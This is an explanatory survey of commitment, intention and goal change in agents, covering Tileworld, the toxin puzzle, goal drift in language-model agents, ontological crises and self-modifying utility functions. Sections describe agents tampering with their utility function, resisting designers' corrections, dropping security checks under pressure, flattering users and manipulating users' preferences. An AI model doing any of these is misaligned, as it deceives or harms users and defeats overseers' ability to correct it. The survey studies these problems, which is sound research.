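Under the postulates, Bobby may even have to keep an intention that has become pointless. Suppose he intends to clean the house at noon and then learns that someone else has cleaned it. He could still clean it, so the database remains coherent and he has to keep the intention. Cohen and Levesque's agent would drop it, because its goal is already true. An engineer could fix this case by making a dirty house a precondition of cleaning, but to fix every case, the engineer would have to foresee every way in which an intention might become pointless.

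The second postulate also means that the newest order always takes priority over earlier ones. Van Zee and colleagues assume that something outside the database has already decided to accept the order. An agent that accepts every order will behave like the first version of Bobby, which never finished anything.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulation called Tileworld to study how readily an agent should consider new options (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). A robot moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and filling holes with tiles to earn points. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear at rates the researcher sets. Thinking takes time, so a hole may vanish while the robot is deciding whether to fill it.

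In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where agents earn points by reaching holes before they disappear. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity, and measured effectiveness as the share of available points an agent earned. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious agents did better because they noticed when a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared.

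Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a later experiment with a richer Tileworld. The original gave agents very little to think about, so the new version added fuel to manage, stockpiles to build and extra points for tiles that matched the shape of a hole. The experiment ran 51 trials of each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change. The most committed agent seldom considered other options before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

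The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, reached a peak and then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a faster world there are more options to consider and less time to consider them, so ignoring most of them saves more time. But each missed opportunity also does more harm, because the agent completes a smaller share of the available tasks. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly every task.

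The results of the two experiments seem to conflict for worlds that change quickly, where Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents overtook the bold ones but Pollack's committed agent never fell behind. One possible reason is that Pollack's strategy lets an agent consider an option that conflicts with its plan if the option looks important enough, so even a bold agent can still pursue a valuable opportunity.

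Both experiments support Bratman's argument that agents with limited time need settled plans, but they do not show that an agent able to think instantly would gain anything from commitment.

### Deciding whether to think again

An agent doesn't have to be equally bold all the time. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let it choose from moment to moment, using an idea from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. They treat thinking as one more action, with its own benefits and costs. By default, the agent takes the next step of its current plan. It reconsiders only if

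expected utility after thinking again − expected utility of the next step − cost of the time > 0

Suppose a robot is carrying a tile to a hole worth 5 points, and there is a 0.2 probability that a hole worth 8 has opened equally close by. If the robot checks, it can expect 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6 points, 0.6 more than if it doesn't. It should check if the time this takes is worth 0.4 points, but not if it is worth 0.8.

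In Tileworld, agents using this method outperformed agents with a fixed level of boldness, but they had the advantage of knowing how likely the world was to change, which Schut and Wooldridge admit is a demanding assumption. The calculation also takes time, so it is worth doing only if it is much quicker than thinking through the whole plan again.

If Schut and Wooldridge are right, the best degree of commitment follows from the agent's beliefs, its utilities and the cost of thinking. The agent still stores a plan, but having adopted the plan gives it no extra reason to carry it out. Decision theorists could accept this without treating intention as a third basic variable.

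### The toxin puzzle

In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which an intention seems to matter even to an agent with plenty of time to think. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will show whether she has the intention. If she does, she will be paid by morning and can keep the money whether or not she drinks. She may not use tricks such as hypnosis or a side bet that she would lose by not drinking.

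Let the money be worth 100 to her and the illness −1:

| | Drinks | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to drink at midnight | 99 | 100 |
| Didn't intend to drink at midnight | −1 | 0 |

By the afternoon, she is better off not drinking, whatever she intended at midnight. She knows this in advance, so it is hard to see how she could intend to drink. Kavka concluded that nobody can form an intention at will, just as nobody can believe something merely because there is a prize for believing it. The woman has an excellent reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, and intentions depend on reasons for the action itself.

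David Gauthier replied that it can be rational for her to drink. He thought she should compare whole courses of action. Forming the intention and drinking is worth 99, while never forming it is worth 0. She can't plan to form the intention and then not drink, because that wouldn't be an intention to drink. In his view, she should carry out her plan when the afternoon comes, since she is still better off than if she had never adopted it. Edward McClennen's theory of "resolute choice" supports a similar answer. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and then follows it, even when it would choose differently if starting afresh.

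Despite his emphasis on commitment, Bratman thought it would be irrational for the woman to drink. He asked how an agent would feel afterwards about having followed the plan. The woman would regret drinking, because the money would already be hers. In a contrasting case, a pianist decides to have only one glass of wine before a performance. At dinner he would rather have a second, but he will be glad afterwards if he refuses it. On Bratman's theory, the pianist should therefore stick to his plan and the woman should not drink. Since she knows she won't drink, she can't intend to, and she doesn't get the money.

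Bratman seems right that drinking the toxin is irrational by the afternoon, when nothing good depends on it. Gauthier's agent does end up a million dollars richer, but the billionaire may be rewarding irrationality, and a reward doesn't make the act rational. Someone designing an agent before the offer was made might still prefer one that would drink.

The puzzle also shows that whether an agent intends something can depend on the definition of intention. A program could store the entry "drink the toxin, tomorrow afternoon" just before midnight and delete it just after. Van Zee and colleagues' database would accept the entry, because drinking is possible, and a scanner that read the database only at midnight would trigger the payment. Under Cohen and Levesque's basic definition, however, the program never intended to drink, because it gave up the goal too soon.

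### Goal drift in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually gets its goal from the standing instructions in its system prompt. Researchers call it goal drift when the agent's behaviour moves away from that goal over time. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured goal drift in a simulated stock market. The agent's goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and no stock served both. Emails and news articles pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

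The main score measures how far this pressure lowers the share of available money that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent to pursue only that goal and ignore the other greatly reduced the drift.

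In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its main goal of cutting emissions, then return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs. Agents were generally worse at selling stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

To find what causes drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the instructions doesn't seem to be the main cause. They then replaced the agent's own earlier messages with random strings, and the more of these there were, the higher the scores. Agents may be copying patterns from their own past behaviour, though Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

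*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same kind of task. GPT-4o mini still drifted, but the others showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when these models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Most models recovered better in a second environment, where they ordered an emergency room queue, so the effect depends on the task.

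Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied agents that completed 12 programming tasks in a row. In one experiment, the instructions told the agent to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code gave reasons for keeping it. The rate at which GPT-5 mini violated the instructions rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth task. The model showed no comparable drift when the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

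Better models have since replaced all of these, so the numbers are weak evidence about current agents. The experiments are still useful for asking whether drift is a reasonable revision of a goal or a failure to keep it. A revision needs a reason, such as learning that the goal is impossible, that someone with authority has changed it, or that pursuing it would do unexpected harm. Random strings and another agent's bad trades give no such reason, so drift in those cases is a failure to keep the goal.

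The comments in the code are harder to classify. In another coding experiment, one comment states that outside auditors have found a critical privacy problem and that the agent must no longer export raw user data. A human programmer who read this would have good reason to stop and ask. But anyone able to edit the code could have written the comment, so it would usually be better for the agent to report the conflict than to change its goal on its own.

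Some of what researchers count as drift is a failure to drop an old goal. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt partway through a run, from profit to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Those two may not have noticed the change, since the researchers edited the original prompt without announcing it. In a separate test, several models correctly identified the goal they should return to and spent new money on it, but didn't sell the stocks they had bought for the earlier goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in teams of agents, where an agent that checks the others' work may keep rejecting results that are already good enough.

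Researchers could distinguish revision from failure by varying the reasons agents receive while keeping the amount of pressure the same. They could give some coding agents a verified notice that the security rules have changed, and others the same number of comments that only praise security. An agent that revises its goals for good reasons should respond only to the notice, while one that changes its goals because of repetition should respond to both.

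### What commitment adds to belief and utility

When a commuter settles on one of two equally good roads, a model of the commuter may need a variable for that past choice. A decision theorist can reply that this variable is just a saved result, like the answer to a sum written on a piece of paper.

An experiment could test this reply by comparing two agents with the same beliefs, utilities and computing speed. One would resist changing its plans, like Pollack's committed agent. The other would also store a plan, but would reconsider it whenever Schut and Wooldridge's formula favoured it. Researchers could then gradually reduce the time that thinking takes for both agents. If the committed agent did better at first but lost its advantage once thinking took almost no time, its commitment would be only a useful substitute for calculation.

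Any remaining advantage would most likely come from dealings with other agents. The traveller's friend, for example, will drive to the airport only if he expects her to be on the plane. The experiment should therefore include tasks in which others can inspect an agent's plan and act on it before the agent does. Some of these should be single encounters between strangers, because in repeated ones an ordinary utility maximiser would also keep its word to protect its reputation. If the committed agent won more in the single encounters, commitment would be worth building into agents for its own sake. Gauthier and Bratman could still disagree about whether such an agent acts rationally when it keeps a commitment that no longer benefits it.

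## What becomes of a goal when the agent's world model or values change

An agent can compare an old plan with a new one by how well each serves its goal, provided the goal still makes sense to it. But a utility function assigns values to outcomes described in the terms of some model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model that lacks those terms, its utility function no longer applies to anything it believes exists.

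de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is roughly the set of things a model treats as real. In one of his examples, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. The agent's predictions improve, but it no longer knows what to aim for.

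This problem arises even when the goal is precisely defined. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an AI that has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, defined as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The first difficulty is that we may not know what carbon is ultimately made of. The second is that even if we do know, we may be unable to find the diamonds in the AI's model.

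### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into the old one and look up its utility there. A new state may correspond to several old ones, each with some probability, and its utility is then the weighted average of theirs. To find a good translation, a program searches for two maps, one in each direction, and tests them like this:

1. Translate a new state into old states.
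2. Use the old model to predict what an action would do.
3. Translate the prediction back.
4. Measure how far it is from the new model's own prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The program runs the same test in the other direction, compares what each model predicts the agent will see, and looks for the maps with the smallest total error.

De Blanc tested this kind of mapping between models on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor it believes has four squares, then learns that there are five. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and the other squares got 0. This seems correct, although "the right-hand end" and "the fourth square from the left" were the same place in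 the old model. De Blanc admits that the goal could also be read as standing one step from the new end, though that reading is strained.

If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four squares, the same map would give the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the new middle square 0.496. The agent would treat the middle square as about half a success, though its old goal didn't allow for partial success.

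The choice is even more arbitrary when one old state splits into two. Suppose a mouse's model contains only "cheese", worth 1, and "no cheese", worth 0. The mouse then learns to tell fresh cheese from mouldy cheese, and finds that 80% of the cheese in its past gambles was fresh. Its new utilities will agree with all its old choices as long as

0.8 × utility of fresh + 0.2 × utility of mouldy = 1

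Many pairs of numbers fit:

| | Fresh | Mouldy |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care about mould | 1 | 1 |
| Wants only fresh cheese | 1.25 | 0 |
| Wants only mouldy cheese | 0 | 5 |

Mice with these three goals would have behaved identically as long as they couldn't tell fresh pieces from mouldy ones. Once they could, and were offered one of each, the second mouse would take the fresh piece, the third would take the mouldy one, and the first would take either.

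De Blanc's method can't produce a utility of 1.25 or 5, because an average of old utilities never exceeds the highest of them. If both kinds of cheese behave as the old model predicted, both get a utility of 1. That is a sensible default, but the method uses only the models' predictions, so it can't determine whether the mouse had liked cheese for its freshness all along. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

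### Caring about things nobody will observe

One way to keep a goal meaningful when an agent's model changes is to define the goal by what the agent observes, since its senses can stay the same. AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way, maximising a reward signal that it observes. De Blanc rejects this approach because people build agents to change the world. The reward signal is only a stand-in for the changes they want, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

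People don't seem to have goals of this kind either. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You'd want your name on the plaque, though you may never find out whether it is. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which models how agents update their causal models, suggests it is reasonable to assume that an agent can always determine its own utility, but the plaque is a counterexample.

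Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that people's values depend mostly on hidden variables in their own models of the world, such as whether a stranger is happy. People care about the true state of these variables, not just their own estimates, but the variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy, and not merely want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person.

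An AI trying to help a person may make wrong predictions if it uses the person's world model, but a better model may leave out the things the person cares about. Learning only from the person's reactions doesn't solve this. Suppose the AI shows the person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person marks down worlds where they notice mass graves in the news but misses killings that no picture shows. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

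### Variables that survive a change of model

Some concepts should carry over from one model to another, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when this is guaranteed. It considers two observers who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as the gas in two distant regions of a container, but whose models use different hidden variables. Each observer's variable must account for all the information the two parts share, so that once we know its value, neither part tells us anything more about the other.

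The first observer's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whichever variable the second uses, if and only if either part alone is enough to work it out. Temperature meets this condition, at least approximately. It can be worked out from either region, and the second observer's variable accounts for everything the regions share, so that variable must contain the temperature. The condition is necessary because the second observer could use the complete state of one part as the hidden variable. The first observer's variable would then have to be a function of that part alone, and the same goes for the other part.

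This is reassuring for de Blanc's agent with its temperature goal, but not in every case. Variables of this kind don't always exist. Whether your name is on the plaque, for example, fails the condition because nothing anyone will observe reveals it. The proof also requires both models to make the same predictions about the two parts, but agents usually change models because the new one predicts something better. And a model can have separate variables for cheese and mould, and the theorem doesn't show which of them the mouse's goal should then depend on.

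A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* suggests giving the agent one very loose model that never changes and defining its utility function only in terms of that model. Every detailed hypothesis about the world must include a rule that assigns each of its states to a state of the loose model. The agent can then learn about the world without losing its goal. But two hypotheses might predict the same observations even though mouldy cheese counts as cheese under only one of them. The agent couldn't use observations to decide which to believe, and the reviewer leaves open what such an agent could learn.

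Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes the principle that learning how the world works shouldn't by itself change what an agent wants. Learning what cheese is made of, for example, shouldn't stop anyone from wanting cheese. Similarly, astronomers who accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun still had to explain why the Sun appears to rise. The principle seems right, but it doesn't provide a method for choosing among several ways to keep the old goal.

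### A goal made entirely of mathematics

The research organisation Orthogonal wants to avoid having to translate a goal when the AI's world model changes. It argues that a goal shouldn't contain human concepts that an AI has to interpret, "because ontologies break and reshape as the AI learns and changes". The goal should instead be a complete mathematical expression, which stays fixed even if the AI changes its beliefs about what the expression evaluates to.

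Orthogonal's main candidate is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, write it out in full. It refers to a computer file instead of a concept. Someone stores a long string of bits, the "question", on a computer. The expression then asks what answer would have appeared later if the file had contained a different question, such as a request for a good way of scoring the AI's actions. It works roughly as follows:

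1. Take every starting state that a universal quantum computer could run as a universe, and give each a weight.
2. Search each universe for the question file, using pairs of programs. The first program in a pair splits the state of the universe into the file and everything else, and the second puts them back together with any file of the same length. Simpler and faster pairs get more weight. Two other large pieces of data, one from before the question existed and one from after, help to pick out our own world.
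3. Swap in the new question and run the universe forward.
4. Search for the answer in the same way. It must carry a digital signature based on its own text and the new question, so that the search doesn't pick up some other file.
5. Read the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives each possible action a score, and combine the scores from all the universes.

Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because it involves infinitely many universes and requires programs that always halt, and no algorithm can identify all such programs. The answer may also be a piece of mathematics that nobody can evaluate. Leake and Persson therefore only ask the AI to guess which action would score highly. They include a symbol for an AI that does this but don't explain how to build one.

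QACI makes reference easier, because a long, unusual string of bits is much easier to identify than happiness. But it still relies on simplicity to pick the right programs. An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, says that a program that extracts the file from one world would return "garbage" from nearly all others, and expresses the hope that the successes will outweigh the failures. If a simple pair of programs found the original question but put the new one where nobody would read it, the expression would refer to the wrong event. Because the expression never changes, the AI couldn't correct this by learning more.

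The person answering the question also has to define a good action. If the answer mentions happy ghosts, the pointers problem returns.

### When an agent would change its own utility function

Some agents may be able to rewrite their goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that discovers a bug. If it types a certain command instead of a move, its utility function will return 1, the maximum, whatever happens. Whether it will type the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

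Suppose the program gets an average utility of 0.5 per move while it is trying to win, and would get 0.1 by its original standard if it stopped trying. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant utility per move adds up to ten times that amount:

| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
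| Ignorant | by its present one, expecting to go on playing as now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | by its present one, expecting its play to change | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, because it can switch to one that gives a utility of 1 at every step, which nothing can beat. The ignorant agent sees no difference and might make the change by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any change it makes to itself leaves its actual behaviour optimal by its original utility function. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered only agents that change themselves when they strictly gain by it.

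Keeping a goal isn't always desirable. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant the agent to learn its values by updating its utility function, it will prefer to stop learning.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what its changes to itself will do. Ontological crises don't arise in its setting, because the utility functions depend only on actions and observations. The mouse that has just discovered mould can't follow the advice to judge by its present utility function, since that function doesn't yet assign a separate value to mouldy cheese.

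### Whose preferences count when people change

People's preferences change too, and an AI can influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this by including a person's state of mind. That state affects how the person rates what the AI does, and the AI's actions can change it.

In one example, an AI can show a user conspiracy theories. The user hates this at first and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it +100. Before the change, he wants the AI never to show him such material, even if he comes to like it. After the change, he wants to see it always. No policy is best by both standards, and someone has to choose between them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose:

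| Preferences that count | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI gains by converting the user, from the third step on |
| Those the person has at the end | The AI can ignore all earlier objections |
| Those the person had at the start | The person can't outgrow them |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help the person to develop better ones |
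| Those at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those at each moment, if the AI looks only one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still use clickbait |
| One set that someone has judged to be correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often only doing nothing passes |

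Several of these standards have rough counterparts in practice. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the first. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles the second, which may help explain why such models flatter their users.

The third standard resembles the way a realistic agent protects its own goal. When an AI applies it to a person, the result can be strange. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An AI that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he gets.

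The last standard is the safest because it rules out making anyone worse off according to any preferences they could come to have. But it would also rule out much useful help. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards either risks harmful influence or is too cautious.

The numbers for the conspiracy theorist could also describe someone who hates exercise until a fitness app gets them into it, and in that case the influence can seem welcome. The reward functions alone therefore can't show which changes are acceptable.

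### Telling a preserved goal from a new one

An experiment could show whether an old goal determines what an agent should want under a new model. Researchers could train a program to fetch cheese before it can tell fresh from mouldy, then make many copies. Each copy would learn the difference through different experiences, none of which rewarded one kind more than the other. If some copies then fetched mouldy cheese and others ignored it, the original goal probably did not assign mouldy cheese a definite value.

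If the copies agreed, their shared learning method might be the reason, rather than their goal. To check this, the researchers could repeat the experiment with programs that had learned to fetch cheese for the energy it provides, and make mouldy cheese provide none. If the copies of these programs rejected mouldy cheese and the earlier copies did not, the difference would be due to the original goal.

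When an agent's values change, its goal can reasonably be considered the same if the new preference follows from the old ones together with true information. Someone who wants to be healthy and stops eating a food after learning that it is harmful has kept the same goal. Suppose instead that Derek wants to be a poet even though he knows he will come to hate being one. His later aversion then replaces his ambition, because no fact he has learned since would have changed his mind earlier.

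This test can identify a replacement but can't show whether it is a bad one, since the person who comes to love exercise may also have a new goal. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models include people's preferences about the change itself. The conspiracy theorist, for example, might object once he learned that the AI had converted him to raise its own score. But an AI could influence these preferences too, so designers would still have to decide which of them to trust.
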